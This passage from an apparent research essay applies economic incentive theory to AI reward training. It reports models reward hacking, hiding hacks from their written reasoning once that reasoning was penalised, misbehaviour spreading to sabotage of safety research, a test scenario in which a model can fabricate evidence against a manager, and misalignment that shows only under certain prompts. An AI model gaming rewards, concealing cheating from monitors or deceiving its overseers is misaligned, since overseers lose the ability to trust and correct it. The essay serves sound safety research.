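| 1% | 100 | 10,400 | 104 | $208 |

Lowering the audit rate from 5% to 1% saves only 16 audits and adds 8,000 answers. So Becker's argument holds to a point for a risk-neutral learner, but noise in the updates limits how rare audits should be.

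Under GRPO, normalisation can also cancel the extra size of a penalty, in which case the developer can't make up for rare checks by making penalties larger.

Deterring people saves money largely because they hear about the penalty and avoid the behaviour it punishes, so the authorities seldom have to impose it. If a model doesn't anticipate audits, the developer has to keep imposing penalties until the model's behaviour changes.

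### When the auditor also responds to rewards

In Becker's theory, the authorities set an offender's chance of detection. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), Agarwal, Lin and colleagues studied what happens when an AI model learns how often to check another model's work. The solver produces an answer, the auditor decides whether to examine it, and training rewards both. They describe the models as behaving as if they respond to incentives, which doesn't require either model to think about its rewards.

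In the simplest version, the solver gains Ω by misbehaving, for instance because its earlier training favoured plausible wrong answers over admissions of ignorance. If the auditor checks, the solver loses D. Behaving well is better for the solver when the probability of an audit times D exceeds Ω. The auditor earns C for catching misbehaviour, loses F for a false alarm, and pays A for every audit. The two sides are in balance when

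probability that the solver behaves = (C − A)/(C + F)

probability of an audit = Ω/D

The penalty D appears only in the formula for the audit rate. Suppose Ω = 1, D = 4, C = 9, and F and A are both 1. The solver behaves 80% of the time and the auditor checks 25% of the time. If the developer raises D to 10, the solver still behaves 80% of the time, but the auditor checks only 10% of the time. The share of answers that are both bad and unchecked rises from 15% to 18%.

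If the solver behaved any better than that, the auditor would lose more from audits than it gained from catches, so it would check less often until the solver benefited from misbehaving again. The developer has to raise the auditor's reward for a catch to improve the solver's behaviour. With C = 19, the solver behaves 90% of the time. Political scientists have known about this for decades from similar games between police and offenders, which George Tsebelis analysed in his 1990 article "Penalty has no impact on crime".

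Agarwal and colleagues point out that the balance isn't generally stable, so two learning models may not settle there. A harsher penalty may well improve the solver's behaviour for a while before the auditor starts checking less.

The result also depends on rewarding the auditor for what it catches. A developer could instead have a program send a random 30% of answers for examination. With D = 4, the expected loss from misbehaving is then 1.2, which exceeds the gain of 1, and the auditor can't choose to examine fewer answers. If the auditor itself has to choose which answers to examine, the developer could plant errors for it to find, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. With the original numbers, auditing stays worthwhile even if the solver never misbehaves, as long as more than 20% of the answers the auditor sees are planted errors. But the auditor would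 then spend a lot of effort examining good work.

Agarwal and colleagues' remedy is to change the rewards during training. They tested it on programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The solver either wrote Python code or abstained, and the auditor either wrote a test intended to make the code fail or let the code pass. A controller repeatedly picked one of eight sets of rewards, used it for a while, and measured the results on separate problems. Over time, it picked the sets that had recently worked well more often. The comparison runs used the same number of optimisation steps.

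| Training | Wrong solutions, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed right-or-wrong reward | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed detailed reward | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The last figure is 52% below the best fixed-reward run. The solver was also right more often when it attempted a problem, so it wasn't refusing at random. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and gave it points for abstaining, it ended up abstaining on nearly every problem.

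On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming test, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong solutions 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward. But it solved fewer problems because it abstained so often. It also did worse than the base model on the overall value the controller was supposed to maximise.

The scores used to calculate this value may explain some of that. A correct solution that passes is worth 1, a wrong solution that the auditor catches is worth 0.5, abstaining is worth 0.1, and an uncaught wrong solution is worth −1. A developer with these values would prefer a caught mistake to an abstention. If the auditor catches more than about 73% of mistakes, even an attempt that is certain to be wrong is worth more than abstaining. Whether that preference makes sense depends on how easily someone can fix a caught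 mistake.

Each result comes from a single training run, and the versions with an auditor used more computing time because the auditor has to write tests and a program has to run them. The comparison supports adjusting rewards as models learn, at least for code. But it changed whole sets of rewards at once, so it doesn't isolate how a harsher penalty affects auditing, and that effect remains a prediction of the theory.

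### Evaluating agents that use many tools

Paying for evaluation may get harder as AI agents gain more tools, such as web browsers, databases and payment systems. Wang and Huang argue this in their Proposition 2. Each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent passes the right data from one to the other. With T tools, of which a fraction f of the pairs interact, the number of qualities is at least

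T + fT(T − 1)/2

Covering each quality uses at least some fixed amount of the evaluation budget, so if the budget grows more slowly than T², the share of qualities it covers approaches zero.

Suppose every pair of an agent's tools interacts and the developer can run five checks per tool. With 10 tools, there are 55 qualities to check and the developer can cover 50. With 100 tools, there are 5,050 and the developer can cover only 500. Connecting a new tool takes about the same work however many the agent already has, but testing it against all the others takes more work with each tool added.

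The result depends on f staying the same as tools accumulate. If only a tenth of pairs interact, the developer with 100 tools can still cover 84% of the qualities. If each new tool interacts with a handful of others, as in much well-organised software, the number of qualities grows only in proportion to T, and an ordinary budget can keep up. The proposition also gives all qualities equal weight, whereas a developer would presumably check important ones, such as payments, before minor ones, such as fonts.

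Wang and Huang also claim that distortion grows as coverage shrinks, until it exceeds the distortion of any system with a given level of coverage. Their proof relies on Proposition 1, which doesn't show that less coverage causes more distortion. In their model, if the evaluation covered nothing, the system would divide its effort exactly as the developer wanted.

At low coverage, the outcome depends on how the evaluation's weight changes. The table shows the total value the system achieves as a share of the best possible. It uses their model with equally important qualities, each improving with the square root of effort, and λ = 0.5, which gives the evaluation and the developer's aims equal influence.

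| Share of qualities covered | Same weight on each covered quality | Same total weight, spread over fewer qualities |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 89% |
| 10% | 96% | 55% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 20% |

If an evaluation covers 1% of the qualities and each of those keeps the same weight, it attracts only about 4% of the system's effort and does little harm. If all of the evaluation's weight falls on that 1%, the system spends 99% of its effort there. The second case seems closer to training an agent on one narrow test, so the warning may often be right, but the proposition doesn't prove it.

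Judging the agent's whole performance with a single score might avoid the rising cost, because one score can depend on many qualities. If the score is the sum of all the qualities, each weighted as the developer weights it, then by Wang and Huang's own formula the system's weights equal the developer's and the distortion disappears. Wang and Huang object that a single score covers only one dimension of quality, since one number can't carry much information about thousands of qualities. They confuse how many numbers the evaluator produces with how many qualities affect those numbers.

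They also argue that a system trained on one score can improve only in the direction in which the score rises fastest, so all other directions are uncontrolled. That does no harm if the total value rises fastest in the same direction, because small movements at right angles to it don't change the total value. Each score carries little information, but training uses thousands of them, for answers that differ in many ways.

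A travel agent program might use a flight search, a calendar and a payment system. Programmers can test them together by checking whether the customer has the right ticket at a reasonable price. This one check will fail if any of the tools or the connections between them goes wrong in a way that affects the booking. Programmers routinely run such tests, which take much less work than testing every pair of tools.

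A single check of the outcome misses any damage that doesn't change the outcome. The program might get a perfect score for booking the right flight even though it left the customer's card number in a public log. The check also doesn't show which tool caused a failure, so the model needs more attempts to learn what to fix. Developers should therefore ask which kinds of damage would leave the score unchanged and spend their evaluation budget on those. An experiment suggested by Wang and Huang would help. It gives the same base model larger and larger sets of tools and measures whether the qualities that the evaluation leaves out get worse.

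### A measure to leave unrewarded

If a developer puts an easy measure of misbehaviour in the reward, a model can learn to change the measure without changing the behaviour it indicates. Economic theory seems to encourage using such measures, since Holmström showed in 1979 that an employer should generally base pay on any signal that adds information about a risk-averse worker's effort. But his result takes the signal as given, so it doesn't cover a model that learns to change it.

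A model's written reasoning is such a signal. Models that cheat on a task often write about it first, so their reasoning helps catch them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during one training run. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in the online discussion *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

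Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Open hacks fell from about 89 to about 80, while silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have counted 10% fewer hacks when the total had risen by 26%.

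In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though there was only one small run of each kind. The effect may vary between models. Cheng notes that Gemini models have generally been better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which might make it easier for training to remove the incriminating parts.

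Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer who follows the same policy can still read the reasoning to find out how a model cheats, then correct the scoring program to catch that trick in every answer, whether or not the model mentioned it. If the developer lowers the score only when the model admits to cheating, training will favour answers in which the model cheats without saying so, just as it would if the developer penalised the admission itself.

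Some pressure on the reasoning is hard to avoid, because developers also choose which runs to continue. Picking the run with the cleanest-looking reasoning out of eight is best-of-n selection, and the KL divergence between the distribution of runs picked this way and the distribution of all runs is about 1.2 nats. A penalty in the training loop can change the reasoning much more, because it applies to every batch of answers.

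## What else keeps weakly paid workers productive

A developer who weakens a reward, or leaves a measure out of it, has to rely on something else to produce good behaviour, as do employers who pay fixed wages. Holmström explains that firms can use weak incentives because they can instead choose each employee's tasks, set rules and decide who gets promoted. Firms also depend on people who will do a decent day's work without a commission. Whether a weak reward is safe for a model depends partly on whether training has anything similar.

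### Unpaid effort and the base policy

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's home-remodelling example, a contractor paid a fixed wage still works for some hours and divides them among tasks as the homeowner asks.

A model's base policy, meaning its behavior before reward training, keeps it productive when the reward is weak. Predicting text gives the model knowledge and skills, and developers usually then train it on examples of following instructions. After that, it will explain how to reset a router, briefly or in full as the user prefers, without being rewarded for it. As the strength of the reward, k, approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the base policy, so a developer who uses a weak reward gets mostly the behavior that this earlier training produced.

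An untrained network has no useful behavior that a strong reward could damage. It would also hardly learn from the reward, since nearly every answer it tried would score zero. With random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular two-token answer about once in ten billion attempts.

A weak reward also preserves the base policy's faults. In Wang and colleagues' example of the political question, the user values a left-leaning reply at 1 and a neutral one at 2. The base policy usually gives the left-leaning reply, so the average value to the user is 1.10 before training. If the developer uses the user's values as scores, with k = 1, the average rises only to 1.23. If the developer exaggerates the scores to 0 and 3, it rises to 1.69.

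With only two answers, exaggerating the scores does the same as raising k. With more answers, the developer can do better by changing the pattern of scores. Suppose every score must lie between 0 and some maximum B, which limits how far training can move the model. Raising the score of answer y slightly changes the average value to the user at the rate

kπ(y)(V(y) − E[V])

where V is an answer's value to the user. This is positive for answers that are better than the trained policy's average and negative for those that are worse. The best scheme, as Wang and colleagues prove, therefore gives B to every answer above that average and 0 to every answer below it.

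The best pass mark depends on how often the base policy already gives excellent answers. Suppose useless, decent and excellent answers are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the base policy gives them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With k = 1 and B = 3, the developer should reward only excellent answers, which gives an average value of 1.48. Scoring the three kinds of answer 0, 1.5 and 3 would give 1.36. But if only 1% of answers are excellent and 39% are decent, the developer should give decent answers full marks too, which gives an average of 0.95 instead of 0.66.

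The scheme can fail badly if the developer is wrong about what users value. In the earlier example, the scoring program gives failures 0, good answers 1 and harmful hacks 2, and the base policy produces them 49%, 50% and 1% of the time. With k = 1 and B = 3, good answers and hacks both get full marks, and average true quality is 0.92. With B = 4, the pass mark rises above 1, so only hacks pass, and average true quality falls to −0.03. The developer could not detect this drop from the program's original scores, because their average rises slightly, from 0.97 to 1.04.

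Wang and colleagues tested a softer version of their scheme with methods that steer a model as it writes, without changing its parameters. GPT-4 judged the answers to be at least as good as those produced with the original scores in about 67% of comparisons. This figure includes ties, so a method that was no better would also get more than 50%. They didn't test the scheme in training, where a model has more opportunity to exploit mistakes in the scores.

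### Rules about what workers may do

Employers often find it easier to ban an activity than to limit it. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of offices that forbid personal phone calls rather than check that they take up no more than 2% of the day. Their theory predicts when such bans make sense.

Suppose an hour of a clerk's work is worth $40 to her firm, and spending t hours a day on a personal project is worth 50t − 10t² dollars to her. The firm pays her a commission of α dollars for each hour's worth of work. She stays on the project until a little more time on it is worth only α dollars an hour to her, at t = (50 − α)/20. If the firm bans the project, she spends those hours on the firm's work.

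| Commission per hour | Hours on the project | Value to the clerk | Value of those hours to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0.5 | $22.50 | $20 |
| $30 | 1.0 | $40.00 | $40 |
| $20 | 1.5 | $52.50 | $60 |
| $0 | 2.5 | $62.50 | $100 |

The firm should allow the project if the commission is above $30 and ban it if the commission is lower. A salesperson on a high commission can therefore have more freedom than an official on a fixed wage. In this theory, much of what people dislike about bureaucracy is a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

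Developers can also restrict models, for instance by withholding a tool or fixing the flaws that let a model cheat. But fixing those flaws matters most when the reward is strong. In the earlier example with good answers, failures and hacks, removing the hacks hardly changes average quality when k is zero but raises it by 1.02 when k is 4.

The clerk's project competes with her paid work, so it tempts her most when that work pays little. A hack collects the reward meant for the real work, so it earns more when k is larger. Similarly, a firm most needs a rule against faking sales figures when commissions are high. Rules against hacking or faking make a strong reward safer, but they don't make up for a weak one.

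### Dividing the work

An employer can also give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, this is the best arrangement even if the two workers are identical. The first worker gets strong incentives, while the second gets weaker ones and a lighter load. Holmström mentions a proposal to have some teachers specialise in soft skills, without holding them responsible for narrow test results.

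The general proof that it helps to assign the tasks to different workers relies on the cost of making workers bear risk. But if nobody can measure one of the tasks at all, splitting them up also helps with risk-neutral workers, because a reward for the measured task can no longer draw anyone away from the other. Some tasks can't be split, though. For example, a homeowner can't easily hire one contractor to be quick and another to be careful with the same kitchen.

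Separating jobs helps models mainly because two networks don't share parameters, so a strong reward for one job can't carry over to the other. Damani and colleagues, for example, trained a second network to judge the first one's answers. But the developer has to pay for two models, and many qualities are as hard to separate as speed and care, such as accuracy and tact in a medical answer, which needs both.

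### Career concerns

An employee on a fixed wage may work hard because she wants a promotion. In the models Holmström describes, nobody knows a new employee's ability at first, including the employee, and employers infer it from her results.

In a simple version, her result is her ability plus her effort plus luck. Ability has variance s² among new employees, and luck has variance σ². When her result is one unit better than expected, employers raise their estimate of her ability by s²/(s² + σ²). If next year's pay rises by the same amount, and a dollar next year is worth δ dollars to her today, each unit of effort earns her

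δs²/(s² + σ²)

With s² = σ² and δ = 0.9, this is 0.45, so she has the same incentive as someone on a 45% commission. The incentive disappears if everyone already knows her ability, or if she is about to retire.

Career concerns can also distort effort, since employees may neglect whatever their superiors don't see. Holmström notes that these concerns can be strong enough to cause wasteful pandering. Firms sometimes base promotion on seniority to weaken career concerns.

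An agent has career concerns only if it expects its current results to affect what happens to it later, and cares about that. Ordinary reward training doesn't require either. The training program scores each attempt at a task and updates the model in the same way whether or not the developer ever releases the model. Developers do choose which models to release, but they can choose a model that never aimed to be released.

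A model might still pick up something like ambition from human writing, or from training that rewards attention to graders. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues studied acted on its beliefs about a grader, but that grader was judging the current task, so the experiment doesn't show that the model cared about its future.

The Frame Colleague scenario, which Jose and Stastny used in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), comes closer to offering a model a promotion. The model is an assistant at a trading firm. It reads that the board will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager turns out to have broken securities rules, and it can fabricate the evidence. Golechha, Black and Bloom used the same scenario in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). In their experiments with different training prompts, it was the only test on which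 misbehaviour wasn't rare.

A model could frame the manager because it wants more influence, or because it is playing a ruthless employee. Either way, the scenario suggests that developers shouldn't try to create career concerns as a substitute for a well-designed reward. Wanting a promotion gives an agent a reason to mislead whoever decides on it, as well as a reason to do good work.

### Crowding out

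Incentives can damage the goodwill that fixed wages rely on, an effect economists call crowding out. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Israel that began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently come to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff.

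Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed in 2003 that a worker offered a large bonus may infer that the job is unpleasant, or that her employer doubts she can do it.

A model in training can't normally draw such conclusions from the size of a reward, because it doesn't see its scores. But the kind of behaviour that earns the reward can affect how the model behaves elsewhere.

The best-known evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained models on programming tasks with exploitable flaws. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the cheating is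 acceptable. Models trained this way still cheated, but the misbehaviour didn't spread.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. The prompt described the available cheats. By the end of training, models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then combined ten measures of misbehaviour into one score, which was between 0.25 and 0.36 in the five runs without inoculation. With inoculation, the models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

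They also trained models on a version of the tasks with the flaws repaired, and misbehaviour didn't increase. The damage therefore came from rewarding cheating, since rewarding the model for passing tests wasn't enough to cause it. Misbehaviour rose along with cheating, so a weaker reward would have helped if training had ended before cheating became common. But repairing the tasks or changing the prompt also prevented the misbehaviour from spreading, without weakening the reward.

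The fine at the day-care centres seems to have made lateness acceptable, and so more common. Permission can likewise make a model learn to cheat sooner, as Jose and Stastny note, but it also keeps the cheating from making the rest of the model's behaviour worse. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to defy its developer only when it goes against the developer's wishes.

This protection seems to depend on giving permission at the time. Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the idea in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model described hacking more favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than the five runs without them.

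They suggest that the documents couldn't override a link between cheating and bad character that the model had learned from far more text. Creating a new link was easier. After they trained the model on about 19,000 documents that associated reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, learning to cheat did make it reason more that way. These results come from one model and one set of tasks, but they are a reason not to rely on what a model says about cheating to predict how training on cheating will change it.

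Other attempts to reproduce the spread from cheating to wider misbehaviour have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation, and a prompt asking the model to cheat led to the most misbehaviour on average. Most of the misbehaviour rates they measured were low and had wide margins of error, so this is weak evidence against inoculation. Some other open models have learned to cheat routinely with almost no wider misbehaviour, so the spread may depend on the model or the tasks.

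Inoculation may also hide some of the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate examples of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Models trained with inoculation prompts behaved well on standard test questions but could still misbehave when given a prompt that resembled the training prompt, even one with the opposite meaning.

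They found the same pattern when they diluted the bad examples with good ones. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers as a Python string.

Most of these models were trained on text that other models had written. When Dubiński and colleagues used inoculation while training a model on its own answers, as reward training does, the hidden misbehaviour was generally less common but didn't disappear. A developer who uses inoculation should therefore also test the finished model on prompts that resemble its training prompts.
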